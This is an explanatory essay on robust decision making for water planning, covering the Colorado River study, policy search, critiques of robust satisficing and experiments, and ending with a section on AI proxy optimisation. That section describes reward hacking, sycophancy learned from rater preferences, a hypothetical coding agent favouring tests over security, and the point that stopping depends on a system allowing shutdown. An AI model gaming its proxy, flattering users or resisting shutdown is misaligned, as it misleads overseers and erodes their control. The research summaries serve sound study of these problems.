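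The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) tested the river system in 23,508 futures, which combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. Some sequences came from measurements, some from reconstructions of the distant past, and some from climate models. In the vulnerability analysis, the analysts repeated some sequences so that each source had equal weight. Other weightings changed the results only modestly.

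The operating guidelines for the two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were due to expire in 2026, and the analysts could not tell what later managers would do. They therefore simulated futures under two sets of operating rules, some in which managers kept the guidelines and others in which they dropped them.

Two of the main tests concerned the flow from the upper states to the lower ones and the level of Lake Mead. The upper states fail the flow test if less than 75 million acre-feet passes Lee Ferry, the dividing point, in any ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) Without new measures, this happened at least once in 19 per cent of the simulations. Scenario discovery traced most of these failures to a long-term average flow below 13.8 million acre-feet a year combined with an eight-year drought averaging below 11.2 million. Both conditions held in 85 per cent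 of the failures (the coverage), and 87 per cent of the simulations where both held were failures (the density).

Lake Mead was in more immediate danger. Its level fell below its limit of 1,000 feet above sea level in 13 per cent of simulations for 2012–2026 and in 40 per cent for 2041–2060. These drops corresponded to an average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought with flow below 13 million, which the river had already experienced.

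The analysts assembled 36 options, including conservation, reuse and desalination, which together could supply or save 6.3 million acre-feet a year at an annual cost of about $7.9 billion. Adopting each option as soon as it was available cut the share of years in which Lake Mead fell below its limit from 22 per cent to about 2 per cent. But in many futures, the states would have paid for far more water than they needed.

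They therefore also simulated adaptive strategies, in which a manager checks the signposts every year and adds options only when a trigger is reached. These are some of the triggers:

| Danger | Warning time | Reservoir level | Five-year average flow, in acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little water passes Lee Ferry | 5 years | Lake Powell, 3,490 feet | 12.39 million |
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | 3 years | Lake Mead, 1,040 feet | 13.35 million |
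| The lower states go short by over 1 million acre-feet in two years | 3 years | Lake Mead, 1,060 feet | 13.51 million |
| The upper states go short by over 25 per cent | None | None | None |

The analysts chose the longest warning time that still gave reasonably accurate predictions. They found no useful warning for shortages in the upper states because the flow varies too much from year to year. The simulated manager therefore acts there only after one shortage has happened. The manager can add up to four options a year but can never withdraw one, so any option added because of a false alarm is permanent.

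The study compared four portfolios of options, ranging from a broad set to only those measures that fitted two different sets of priorities. Conservation in towns and industry was needed soon in nearly every simulation under all four portfolios, which made it a sensible place to start. The need for other options depended much more on future conditions. In one portfolio, the manager used seawater desalination in California in only about 15 per cent of simulations, and imported water from the Missouri basin in about 30 per cent. The states could postpone such projects while they watched the signposts.

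The Bureau of Reclamation assumed that planning and construction for every option would begin in 2013, which it acknowledged was unrealistic. This gave the simulated managers an advantage over real ones, since each option would be ready as early as possible. Even so, the portfolios changed little before the late 2020s, because few options could be ready sooner. In some of the driest futures, the system failed even with every available option in use.

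Evan Bloom, a member of the RAND team, later varied the triggers. Setting them to respond earlier reduced failures but raised the possible cost. Bloom also simulated how a planner's beliefs would change in a future where the river's flow declined severely. The planner starts by giving a severe decline a 25 per cent chance, a milder decline 50 per cent, and all other outcomes 25 per cent. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the other outcomes but still can't be sure how severe the decline is. Bloom's version of the strategy therefore uses the triggers to prompt a formal review, where managers weigh the new evidence before committing to large investments.

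Interest in these methods has continued. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) points to an unexpectedly long and severe drought. Material Zeff (2024) presented on the river's post-2026 operating rules again samples a wide range of flows without first assigning them likelihoods.

### Letting an optimiser set the triggers

The Colorado analysts worked out triggers for each danger separately. In direct policy search, an optimiser adjusts the whole rule at once. The analyst writes the rule as a formula that turns observations into actions, leaving some of its numbers unset. The optimiser tries different values for those numbers, simulates each version of the rule in many futures, and keeps altering the versions that do best.

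Julianne Quinn and colleagues applied this to the polluted lake in 2017. A fixed plan for a century needs 100 numbers, one for each year's release of pollution. Their rule needs only six:

$$a_t = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w_j \left|\frac{X_t - c_j}{r_j}\right|^3$$

As before, $X_t$ is the pollution in the lake and $a_t$ is the town's release, which the town keeps between 0.01 and 0.1. The optimiser chooses two values for each of $w$, $c$ and $r$, which determine how the release changes as the lake gets dirtier. Quinn and colleagues found that such rules gave better and more robust trade-offs than fixed plans, with much less computing. But to use them, the town has to measure the lake's pollution accurately. If pollution passes the critical level before the town detects it, cutting releases may not restore the lake.

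*Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a related search for ways to manage the river. An evolutionary algorithm called Borg changes the operating rules and scores them on eight objectives, which cover water storage and supply in the upper and lower states.

Direct policy search closely resembles reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In both, an algorithm adjusts a rule, called a policy, that turns observations into actions, and judges the rule by its results over many runs. An engineer using reinforcement learning typically combines the objectives into one reward and looks for the policy with the highest average total reward. An RDM analyst keeps the objectives separate, tests the resulting rules in futures that the search did not use, and leaves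 people to choose among them. The analyst's rule may also be simple enough to draw on a chart, unlike a neural network's policy, which can contain millions of numbers.

These differences lie more in practice than in mathematics. Engineers can also train a policy in varied simulated worlds or give it several rewards. A rule that an analyst tunes to do well on average in fifty futures depends on those fifty, much as a trained policy depends on its training environment.

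Harrison Zeff and colleagues used rules of this kind in 2016 to coordinate the plans of the four North Carolina water utilities that serve Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill. Each utility regularly estimates the risk that its reservoirs will run too low. Different levels of risk trigger restrictions on water use, purchases from a neighbour, or new construction. Restrictions and purchases lower the risk, so they can also delay construction. The utilities met their goals at much lower cost, and with less building, when they shared new infrastructure as well as water.

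Cooperation also made each city depend on the others' choices. In a 2014 study of the same region, Jonathan Herman, Zeff and colleagues found that plans optimal under expected conditions did much worse when the assumptions changed modestly. Growth in demand mattered most, and slowing it from about 3 per cent a year to 2.4 per cent made the whole region substantially more robust. The shared rules work only if future councils follow them, and a city with water to spare will be most tempted to keep it during a drought, when its neighbours need it most.

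## Whether robust satisficing is a sound rule of choice

RDM's developers often recommend choosing among the tested and revised strategies by robust satisficing, which means preferring the option that stays good enough over the widest range of futures or probability distributions. In *Tough enough?*, the Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this rule is sound. They find it appealing, but they suspect that it relies on the probabilities it is supposed to replace, and they ask why anyone should settle for an option that is only good enough.

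### The trouble with a single best guess

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change is too weak to determine all the relevant probabilities, but he advises estimating them anyway and maximising expected value: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded."

Mogensen and Thorstad think a worry about this advice motivates most arguments for robustness. An option that is best under one's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence also allows. The town with the polluted lake faced this problem, since the releases that suited its scientists' estimate would have been disastrous if the lake tipped early.

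A follower of Broome can fairly reply that the town's best guess in the lake example was too narrow. If the town had given early tipping even a 3 per cent chance, the cautious strategy would have had the higher expected value. But widening the guess does not help the council whose hydrologists give two figures for the chance of a dry future, 10 and 50 per cent. The river is the better choice at one figure and the reservoir at the other, and the evidence does not favour either figure.

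One response is to keep every probability that the evidence allows. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability, and they often picture the set of distributions as a committee whose members each hold one of them. Suppose the council accepts any chance of a dry future between 10 and 50 per cent. As that chance rises, the river's expected net benefit falls from 90 to 50 and the reservoir's from 69 to 65. The council then needs a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities, and there are several:

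| Rule | What it permits | Result for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any option that is best under at least one distribution | Either |
| Maximal | Any option that no single alternative beats under every distribution | Either |
| Conservative | Only an option that is best under every distribution | Neither |
| MaxMinEU | The option with the highest minimum expected utility | Reservoir |
| HurwiczEU | The option with the best mix of minimum and maximum expected utility | River, if the maximum has a weight above 0.42 |
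| Starr's domain criterion | The option that is best over the largest share of distributions | River, with 58% |
| Robust satisficing, threshold 60 | The option that is good enough over the largest share | Reservoir, with 100% against 75% |

Mogensen and Thorstad extend their complaint about the single best guess to the first five rules. One member of the committee can make an option permissible under the Liberal and Maximal rules, even if all the others think it terrible, and can block any option under the Conservative rule. MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU depend only on the most extreme members.

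If the council cannot exclude any distribution, MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU compare plans only by their best and worst payoffs. For example, two plans might both pay 100 in a wet climate and nothing in a dry one, while in a moderate climate the first pays 80 and the second 10. The expected payoff of each plan runs from 0 to 100, so both rules rank them equal. If the second plan paid 1 in a dry climate, MaxMinEU would favour it, and so would HurwiczEU unless the council gave the minimum no weight. Most people would want the first plan, because it pays much more in a moderate climate.

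Another argument for robustness is that a strategy that survives everything the analysts could think of may also be more likely to survive what they did not think of, much as a bridge built with a large safety margin may withstand an unforeseen load. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a version of this argument but are not sure that they endorse it. The argument depends on the unimagined dangers resembling the imagined ones, which is hard to check.

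Supporters of robust satisficing also need to say when it applies, because they accept expected utility where the probabilities are good. Schwartz and colleagues compare three kinds of probability. Two fair dice add up to seven in six of 36 equally likely ways. If 300 of 10,000 middle-aged men develop prostate cancer, a doctor may infer a 3 per cent chance for the next patient. A baseball fan who gives the New York Yankees a 25 per cent chance of winning the World Series is expressing confidence. Schwartz and colleagues admit that these kinds overlap, since the dice may be uneven and the doctor has to decide which earlier patients count as similar. They suggest asking whether more information would make the number meaningful, but concede that this is hard to answer. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence about the town's rainfall and still disagree about whether to maximise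 expected utility or look for robustness.

### Whether counting brings probabilities back

Robust satisficing requires comparing in how many futures, or under how many probability distributions, each option does well enough. Critics suspect that these counts are really probabilities. If a strategy scores 1 in each future where it passes and 0 in the rest, the share of futures in which it passes equals its expected score when all the futures are equally likely. Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged in 1972 that their count of the plans left open was equivalent to Laplace's rule in this way. Starr's criterion explicitly gives equal weight to every probability distribution.

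An RDM analyst might try to escape by counting distributions instead of futures, and so avoid saying how likely any future is. Leonard Savage, who proposed the regret rule, had an argument against this kind of escape. For the town, it runs as follows:

1. The evidence supports exactly one probability of a dry future, but the council does not know which. It might be 10 or 50 per cent.
2. The council gives each of these figures a probability of its own, called a second-order probability. Say it gives each one half.
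3. If the council learned that the evidence supported 10 per cent, it would adopt 10 per cent itself, and likewise for 50.
4. The council's own probability of a dry future must then be $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

In general, if $P(H)$ is the probability that the evidence supports for some event $H$, then

$$\Pr(H) = \sum_x x \,\Pr\big(P(H) = x\big)$$

The council wanted to avoid relying on a single probability but has ended up with one, 30 per cent. Spreading weight evenly over the range from 10 to 50 per cent also gives this figure. At 30 per cent, the river has a higher expected benefit than the reservoir, 70 against 67, yet robust satisficing with a threshold of 60 recommends the reservoir. A critic can therefore say that the council has a probability and is ignoring it. Some philosophers criticise the third step, but Mogensen and Thorstad note that similar principles about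 objective chance lead to the same result.

They offer a reply that rejects the first step. Probabilities are defined over a sample space, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that the correct response to incomplete evidence is a whole set of probabilities, and that even an ideally rational person would have no single one. On this view, no member of the set is the true one, so the share of members under which an option is acceptable is not a probability. Similarly, if seven of a council's nine members vote for a plan, it does not follow that the plan has a seven-in-nine chance of being right.

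Mogensen and Thorstad find this reply interesting but are not wholly persuaded, because the share may seem important only to people who already think of it as a probability. RDM's developers also tend to describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

Even if the share is not a probability, someone has to decide how to measure it. The river is the better option over 58 per cent of the range if the council spreads its weight evenly over the probability of a dry future, but over only 44 per cent if it spreads its weight evenly over the odds of dry to wet, which run from 1 to 9 up to evens. Under the second measure, Starr's criterion switches to the reservoir. Robust satisficing with a threshold of 60 avoids this problem in the example because the reservoir meets the threshold across the whole range, but few real strategies do.

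The reply fails altogether when analysts count futures, which is the most common kind of count in RDM. Exactly one future will happen, so the futures do form a sample space, and counting them equally has the same effect as giving them equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid here, and it seems hard to avoid for anyone who simply chooses the strategy with the highest count.

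In practice, many RDM analysts use the results differently, bringing in probabilities openly at the end. *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016), a set of slides on climate modelling, includes a chart for the Colorado River with the probability of one scenario on each axis. One region marks the probabilities at which current management is best, and another marks those at which the states may need much more drastic measures. Readers can find their own probabilities on the chart. This approach largely meets the objection, but the decision then rests on people's probabilities rather than on robust satisficing.

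Even so, some equal weighting may remain. The town's leak repairs were worth buying if the scenario of low rainfall and high demand had a probability above 20 per cent. That threshold came from the repairs' average saving within the scenario, and such averages usually count every simulated future equally. If the mildest futures in the scenario are much more likely than the worst, the expected saving is smaller than that average and the threshold should be higher than 20 per cent.

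### Why good enough and not best

Even if counting cases is legitimate, the council could look for the option that is best in the most cases, as Starr did, rather than the one that is good enough in the most cases. RDM's developers often contrast robustness with optimising, but Starr's criterion combines the two.

Simon's reasons for satisficing do not settle whether robust satisficing is sound, because they concern when to stop searching, whereas RDM analysts compare strategies side by side. Mogensen and Thorstad look for a better reason in voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter. Starr's criterion then amounts to plurality voting, in which every voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing amounts to approval voting, in which every voter approves of all the options that are good enough by that voter's distribution and the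 option with the most approvals wins.

Plurality voting has the well-known fault that a popular option can lose if it is split into similar versions. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the combination is then split into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and the 60 per cent divide equally between them, the tax alone wins by 40 to 30 to 30, although most voters like it less than either version. With approval voting, voters who approve of one version will usually approve of the other. If the 60 per cent approve of both versions and the rest approve only of the tax, each version gets 60 per cent and the tax gets 40.

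Vote-splitting may be an even worse problem for Starr's criterion than for elections. Voters can abandon a hopeless candidate, but the criterion always counts each probability distribution in favour of the strategy that performs best under it. Analysts can also divide any strategy into as many versions as they like, so the result may depend on how finely they describe the options.

The advantage of approval voting has two conditions. The threshold must be low enough for voters to approve of more than their favourite, or approval voting turns back into plurality voting. It must also stay the same whatever else is on the list. The economist Amartya Sen expressed the relevant kind of consistency in a condition called alpha. If $f(S)$ contains the winners from a list of options $S$, and $S'$ is a shorter list taken from $S$, then

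$$x \in f(S) \text{ and } x \in S' \;\Rightarrow\; x \in f(S')$$

A winning option must still win when other options are removed. A fixed threshold satisfies this condition because each option's approvals do not depend on the other options.

A threshold on regret does not meet this consistency condition, because regret compares each strategy with the best one available. The town's council had a related problem. It was minimising its largest regret, so when a court banned plan A, it had to switch from plan B to plan C. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think that consistency matters much more, and that RDM analysts should use fixed thresholds instead of regret.

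They add an argument about catastrophes. If people discovered that runaway warming would make the planet uninhabitable, and that nobody could now prevent this, every available strategy would have zero regret. Measured against a fixed threshold, the outcome would still count as a catastrophe.

Some economists would reject the demand for consistency. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately violate such conditions. On that view, the council that switched from B to C after losing A made no mistake. This defence is more convincing when losing an option changes what the council will have to answer for than when an analyst has only relabelled the options.

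The voting analogy also has a gap that Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being the best method, and some other methods need no threshold. The most obvious alternative is to let each voter give every option a score, and then to average the scores. If the voters are $m$ probability distributions $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the scores are expected utilities, the average is

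$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} EU_i(p_k) = EU_i(\bar{p})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average distribution. Averaging the scores therefore gives the same answer as maximising expected utility with the average probabilities. It satisfies Sen's condition, and splitting an option into two similar versions does no harm. For the town it favours the river, by 70 to 67 again. Someone who accepts the voting analogy and has no special reason for a threshold may thus end up where Broome started.

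### When the rule ties and when it ignores too much

There is a special reason to use a threshold when falling below it is a different kind of event, such as a city running out of water. In other cases, the rule can ignore large differences between options. If the threshold is 60, a plan that scores 60 in every future ties with one that scores 90 in every future. Slote, who thought that people may knowingly choose less than the best, would allow a council to choose the first plan. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. The council would use it to make a shortlist, then remove any dominated option, one that another option matches or beats in every future.

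This repair works because, with a fixed threshold, a dominated option can never pass in more futures than the one that dominates it, so the rule can at worst tie them. But the repair does not help when an option falls just short of dominating another. Suppose the threshold is 60, and one plan yields 61 in all of 100 futures while another yields 500 in 99 of them and 59 in the last. Neither dominates the other, so a council that follows the rule must take the first plan. It gives up 439 units in each of 99 futures to avoid missing the threshold by one unit in the last.

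The threshold may be arbitrary. If the chance of a dry future lies between 10 and 50 per cent, a threshold of 66 favours the reservoir, which is good enough over 75 per cent of that range, compared with 60 per cent for the river. A threshold of 67 favours the river, by 57.5 per cent to 50. Few councils could say why they should set the threshold at 66 rather than 67. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with "small regret", but Mogensen and Thorstad found no account in their work of how small it has to be, so decision makers presumably have to decide for themselves.

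Expected utility involves arbitrary choices too, such as what value to put on fish deaths and what probability to give a drought. A threshold is less arbitrary when an engineer can say exactly how much water a hospital needs. If no such figure exists, reporting the leading option at each threshold is more honest than picking one.

### Framing a decision and making it

RDM's developers could say that most of this criticism does not apply to their method. Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Lempert also pointed out to Mogensen and Thorstad that some RDM studies compare several rules of choice.

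Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) largely agrees with this account. A decision theorist normally starts with a finished table of options, possible states of the world and consequences, and asks how to choose among the options. Helgeson often finds no decision rule in the applied work on deep uncertainty. The main contribution of that work is to help people build the table.

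Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts divided all combinations of temperature and rainfall into two states, according to whether the existing system would have at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. Helgeson labels the combinations that fall below this threshold "Too Dry" and the rest "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the "Too Dry" state is, rather than forecast the region's climate in detail.

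This simplicity moves part of the analysts' uncertainty from the states to the consequences. "Too Dry" covers both a system that is 94 per cent reliable and one that is 30 per cent reliable, so nobody can put a single value on keeping the existing reservoirs if that state occurs. Scenario discovery can make the table even less precise. In a Californian study of urban water demand with 16 uncertain inputs, the analysts chose two scenarios to describe the conditions in which a plan failed. But the plan succeeded in 39 per cent of the simulated futures inside one of them, "Rapid Growth", and a quarter of all its failures lay outside both scenarios.

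Building the states around one plan also gives that plan a special status. The line between "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough" marks where the existing system fails, and a different line might show the strengths of an alternative. RDM analysts can reply that they repeat the process with other plans, so people see the problem framed in several ways. Decision theorists usually expect deliberation to end with one definitive table, but that may be too much to ask when the parties disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, used the polluted lake to show how analysts could use quantitative analysis in such a dispute without first imposing one framing on everyone.

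Helgeson's account explains much of RDM's appeal and makes the faults of robust satisficing less damaging, but it does not remove them. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that any method for framing decisions must assume something about what makes a decision good, or it could not determine which information to emphasise. In the Boston study, for example, the 95 per cent threshold fixed the states before anyone made a choice. A council that sees only where each plan passes and fails will find it hard to choose on any other basis.

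*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends RDM and related methods as rules of thumb for institutions. It separates the question of which act is right from the question of how people should decide. Someone may believe that the right act is always the one with the highest expected utility and still think it a mistake to calculate expected utilities every time. A parent who did so before helping a child would be cold and probably a worse parent. A water agency might likewise make better decisions by stress-testing its plans than by trying to estimate probabilities it cannot know. RDM resembles a rule of thumb in that its users deliberately ignore some information and combine the search for options with the choice between them. Simple rules can also predict better than complicated ones when data are scarce, because a complicated rule may fit chance patterns in the data.

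This defence greatly weakens the objection about hidden probabilities, since a useful rule of thumb may well contain a crude assumption. But it also makes the soundness of RDM a factual question. Lempert and colleagues accepted this in 2006, when they wrote that RDM's claim to improve decisions must ultimately be tested empirically.

### Experiments with RDM's tools

The earliest of the main experiments, reported in *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses* (Budescu, Broomell and colleagues, 2014), tested how people handle vague probabilities when they stand to lose. The choices resembled Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, in which people who want to draw a red ball usually prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. To illustrate with invented figures, a person might choose between paying $5 and drawing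 from an urn of 100 balls, of which between 20 and 60 are red, and losing $10 if the ball is red. The expected loss from the gamble is between $2 and $6. Participants tended to choose the safe action even when it was expensive, and more often as the range of possible probabilities widened.

Budescu and colleagues then compared two aids. With the first, people gave their own probabilities and the aid calculated the expected value of each action, much as Broome would advise. The second graphed the expected values over the whole range of plausible probabilities, which is closer to RDM. Both aids made people less inclined to avoid vagueness, and the type of aid affected how they approached the problem. A cautious maximin rule described people's choices fairly well, and so did expected value with probabilities inferred from the available information, particularly when the range was narrow or people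 had an aid.

These results partly support each side. People respond to vagueness in a way that a single best guess doesn't capture, but some of that response faded once they had help with the arithmetic. Whether they then chose better depends on whether their original caution was reasonable, and Broome and RDM's developers disagree about that.

Parker and colleagues ran two experiments on scenario discovery and also interviewed experts about scenarios from different sources. The experts found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for working out the scope of a problem. They thought scenarios from scenario discovery contained more relevant information and were more useful for seeing and choosing between trade-offs. In the experiments, users liked rotated axes, which combine inputs to make a scenario simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the inputs were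 similar in kind. An axis that added rainfall to interest rates, for instance, might make little sense to them. These findings concern what people prefer and find useful, and people may like a tool that does not improve their decisions.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of whether RDM's way of presenting uncertainty changes decisions. Participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of options for managing a fishery, with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty, and had to recommend a strategy. The tool presented the uncertainty to one group as a forecast with best-estimate probabilities, and to the other as a set of alternative scenarios. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty significantly more often, apparently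 because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

This is good evidence that scenarios lead people towards robust choices, but much weaker evidence that those choices are better. According to a Columbia Climate School description of the project, the researchers planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, or made the "right" decision. Someone who trusted the forecast and maximised expected value might have chosen a different strategy for good reasons, and would then have counted as less successful. If the scenario group looked mainly at the worst futures, its choices are also open to the objection that Mogensen and Thorstad raise against MaxMinEU, that it depends only on extremes.

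Related research has the same weakness. *Defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered AI* (2023) argues that studies of how to display uncertainty are often presented as a way to improve decisions, but seldom give participants a well-defined decision to make. Most measure how accurately people read a chart and how confident they feel about their answers.

Evidence from real decisions would be more convincing, but RDM dates only from around 2000, and the decisions its developers care about most, such as plans for 2100, take decades to play out. Even when the results are known, each city will have followed only one plan, so nobody will know how it would have fared with another. Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether the poor record of traditional forecasting could serve as evidence for RDM instead, but reply that it counts equally in favour of every alternative to forecasting,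 including methods that nobody has invented yet. They add that people with good evidence about which ways of deciding work over a century would not be so deeply uncertain.

Researchers could collect evidence much faster from decisions that recur every month, such as how much water to release from a reservoir. But an agency that has made the same decision hundreds of times also has the records to estimate the probabilities, and then even RDM's developers recommend maximising expected utility.

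## What goes wrong when an AI system optimises one objective

The number that a machine learning model optimises may differ from what people want, and then better optimisation can make things worse. A shortage of data is often not the main problem, since a model may learn from millions of examples.

### From a loss to a reward

Training starts with a measure of error called the loss. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the simplest case, fitting a straight line to a set of points. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points, and the computer looks for the slope and intercept that make it smallest. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers instead of two. If $\theta$ stands for all of them, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

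$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output on example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct output, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $N$ is the number of examples. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text in this way.

Many tasks have no correct output to copy. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, with a reward function that, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, put it, tells the system the value of every combination of situation and action. For a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Nobody can write such a formula for good advice, so engineers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual formula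 for the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If answer $a$ scores one point higher than another answer, raters are expected to prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, so it is optimising a prediction of what raters would choose, and raters sometimes choose flattery. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth attributes the sycophancy of some language models to this.

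### Omission, mismeasurement and change

Suppose the town trains a program to run its reservoir at the lowest cost. If the objective leaves out the river's health, the program may kill the fish to save a little money. The town could add the number of fish to the objective but measure it wrongly, for example with a sensor that mistakes driftwood for trout. Even with a perfect objective, a program trained on data from thirty wet years may let the reservoir get too low before a drought. Engineers call this last problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

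Dariusz Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* describes a well-known case of mismeasurement in American health care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. More accurate cost predictions would only have reproduced the inequality in spending more closely.

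Robust decision making (RDM) simulates many futures and was designed mainly to handle distribution shift. It also offers some protection against omissions, because the parties can name several measures and someone may raise a concern, such as fish, that a single objective would leave out. It helps much less when a measure is faulty, because scoring more futures with the same measure does not correct the error. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst data within a set distance of the training data, has the same weakness because it does not correct the loss function.

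### When a proxy does harm

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what people value. Proxies are often useful, and maximising one can do a lot of good before it does any harm.

Suppose an AI coding agent has 100 hours to divide between making a program pass its tests, which the company measures, and making it secure, which the company does not. Let $m$ and $n$ be the hours spent on each. Extra hours on either become less and less useful, so the program's true value, in invented units, is

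$$U = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}, \qquad m + n = 100$$

The agent starts with the same split the company's programmers used, 20 hours on tests and 80 on security. Its reward depends only on $m$.

| Hours on tests (the proxy) | Hours on security | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 65 | 35 | 14.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Up to 50 hours on tests, the proxy and the true value rise together, and a manager who checked the program then would conclude that the reward was working. By 80 hours, the true value has lost all of its gain. If the company required at least 40 hours on security, the agent would stop at 60 hours on tests, with a true value of 14.1. But the company can enforce that rule only if it can tell which hours were actually spent on security.

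*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of features that people value, each with a lowest possible level, and assumes that limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI system maximises a proxy objective that includes only some of these features. The paper proves that if this leads to a settled state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could still raise its score by lowering an omitted feature to increase an included one.

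That may or may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem adds a condition called compactness: for any level of true utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a system that keeps pushing the world in any one direction eventually runs out of resources or brings true utility below that level. Under this condition, and if some omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level. In their example, a website ranks posts, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the proxy includes, the site ends up worse than it began.

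Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It does not guarantee harm when the omitted features cannot fall very far, and it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too. Neth's example has two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and a true value of $x + y$. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, its value rises slightly from 4.

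Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. The proxy's maximum then cannot be the best state. Actual Balance is stronger and compares the outcome with the present state, $s_0$. It requires some omitted feature $k$ that is now above its lowest level, such that

$$u(s_0) > u(s) \quad \text{for every feasible } s \text{ in which } k \text{ is at its lowest level}$$

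Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The coding agent meets this condition, because a program with no security work is worth at most 10 and the company started with 13.4.

Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness, because it only requires asking whether losing some unmeasured thing entirely would be worse than the present. But all these results concern where maximisation ends up and do not show how soon the decline begins. Engineers always stop training at some point, and a system may lack the power to drive anything to its lowest level.

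Neth also measures the damage as "ideal proxy loss", the gap between the best achievable true value and the true value that results from optimising the proxy. For the coding agent, this gap is 4.1. Ideal proxy loss is regret applied to the choice of an objective. If measuring security properly would cost the company less than 4.1, it should do so.

### Stopping or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted features fixed, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, or letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that, for a system that wastes nothing, true utility rises at least for a while if the proxy contains the features that true utility is currently most sensitive to. For the coding agent, an extra hour on tests is at first worth twice as much as an extra hour on security, so the company is right to reward tests. At 50 hours the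 two are worth the same, and the company should stop.

Neth objects that a company able to measure all this would not need a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop when things seem to be getting worse. This resembles an RDM signpost and has the same difficulty with delays. A security hole may stay hidden until long after the agent has finished, and the company must then work out whether the agent caused it. The rule also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

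### Evidence from trained models

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the large model's score followed

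$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the problem.

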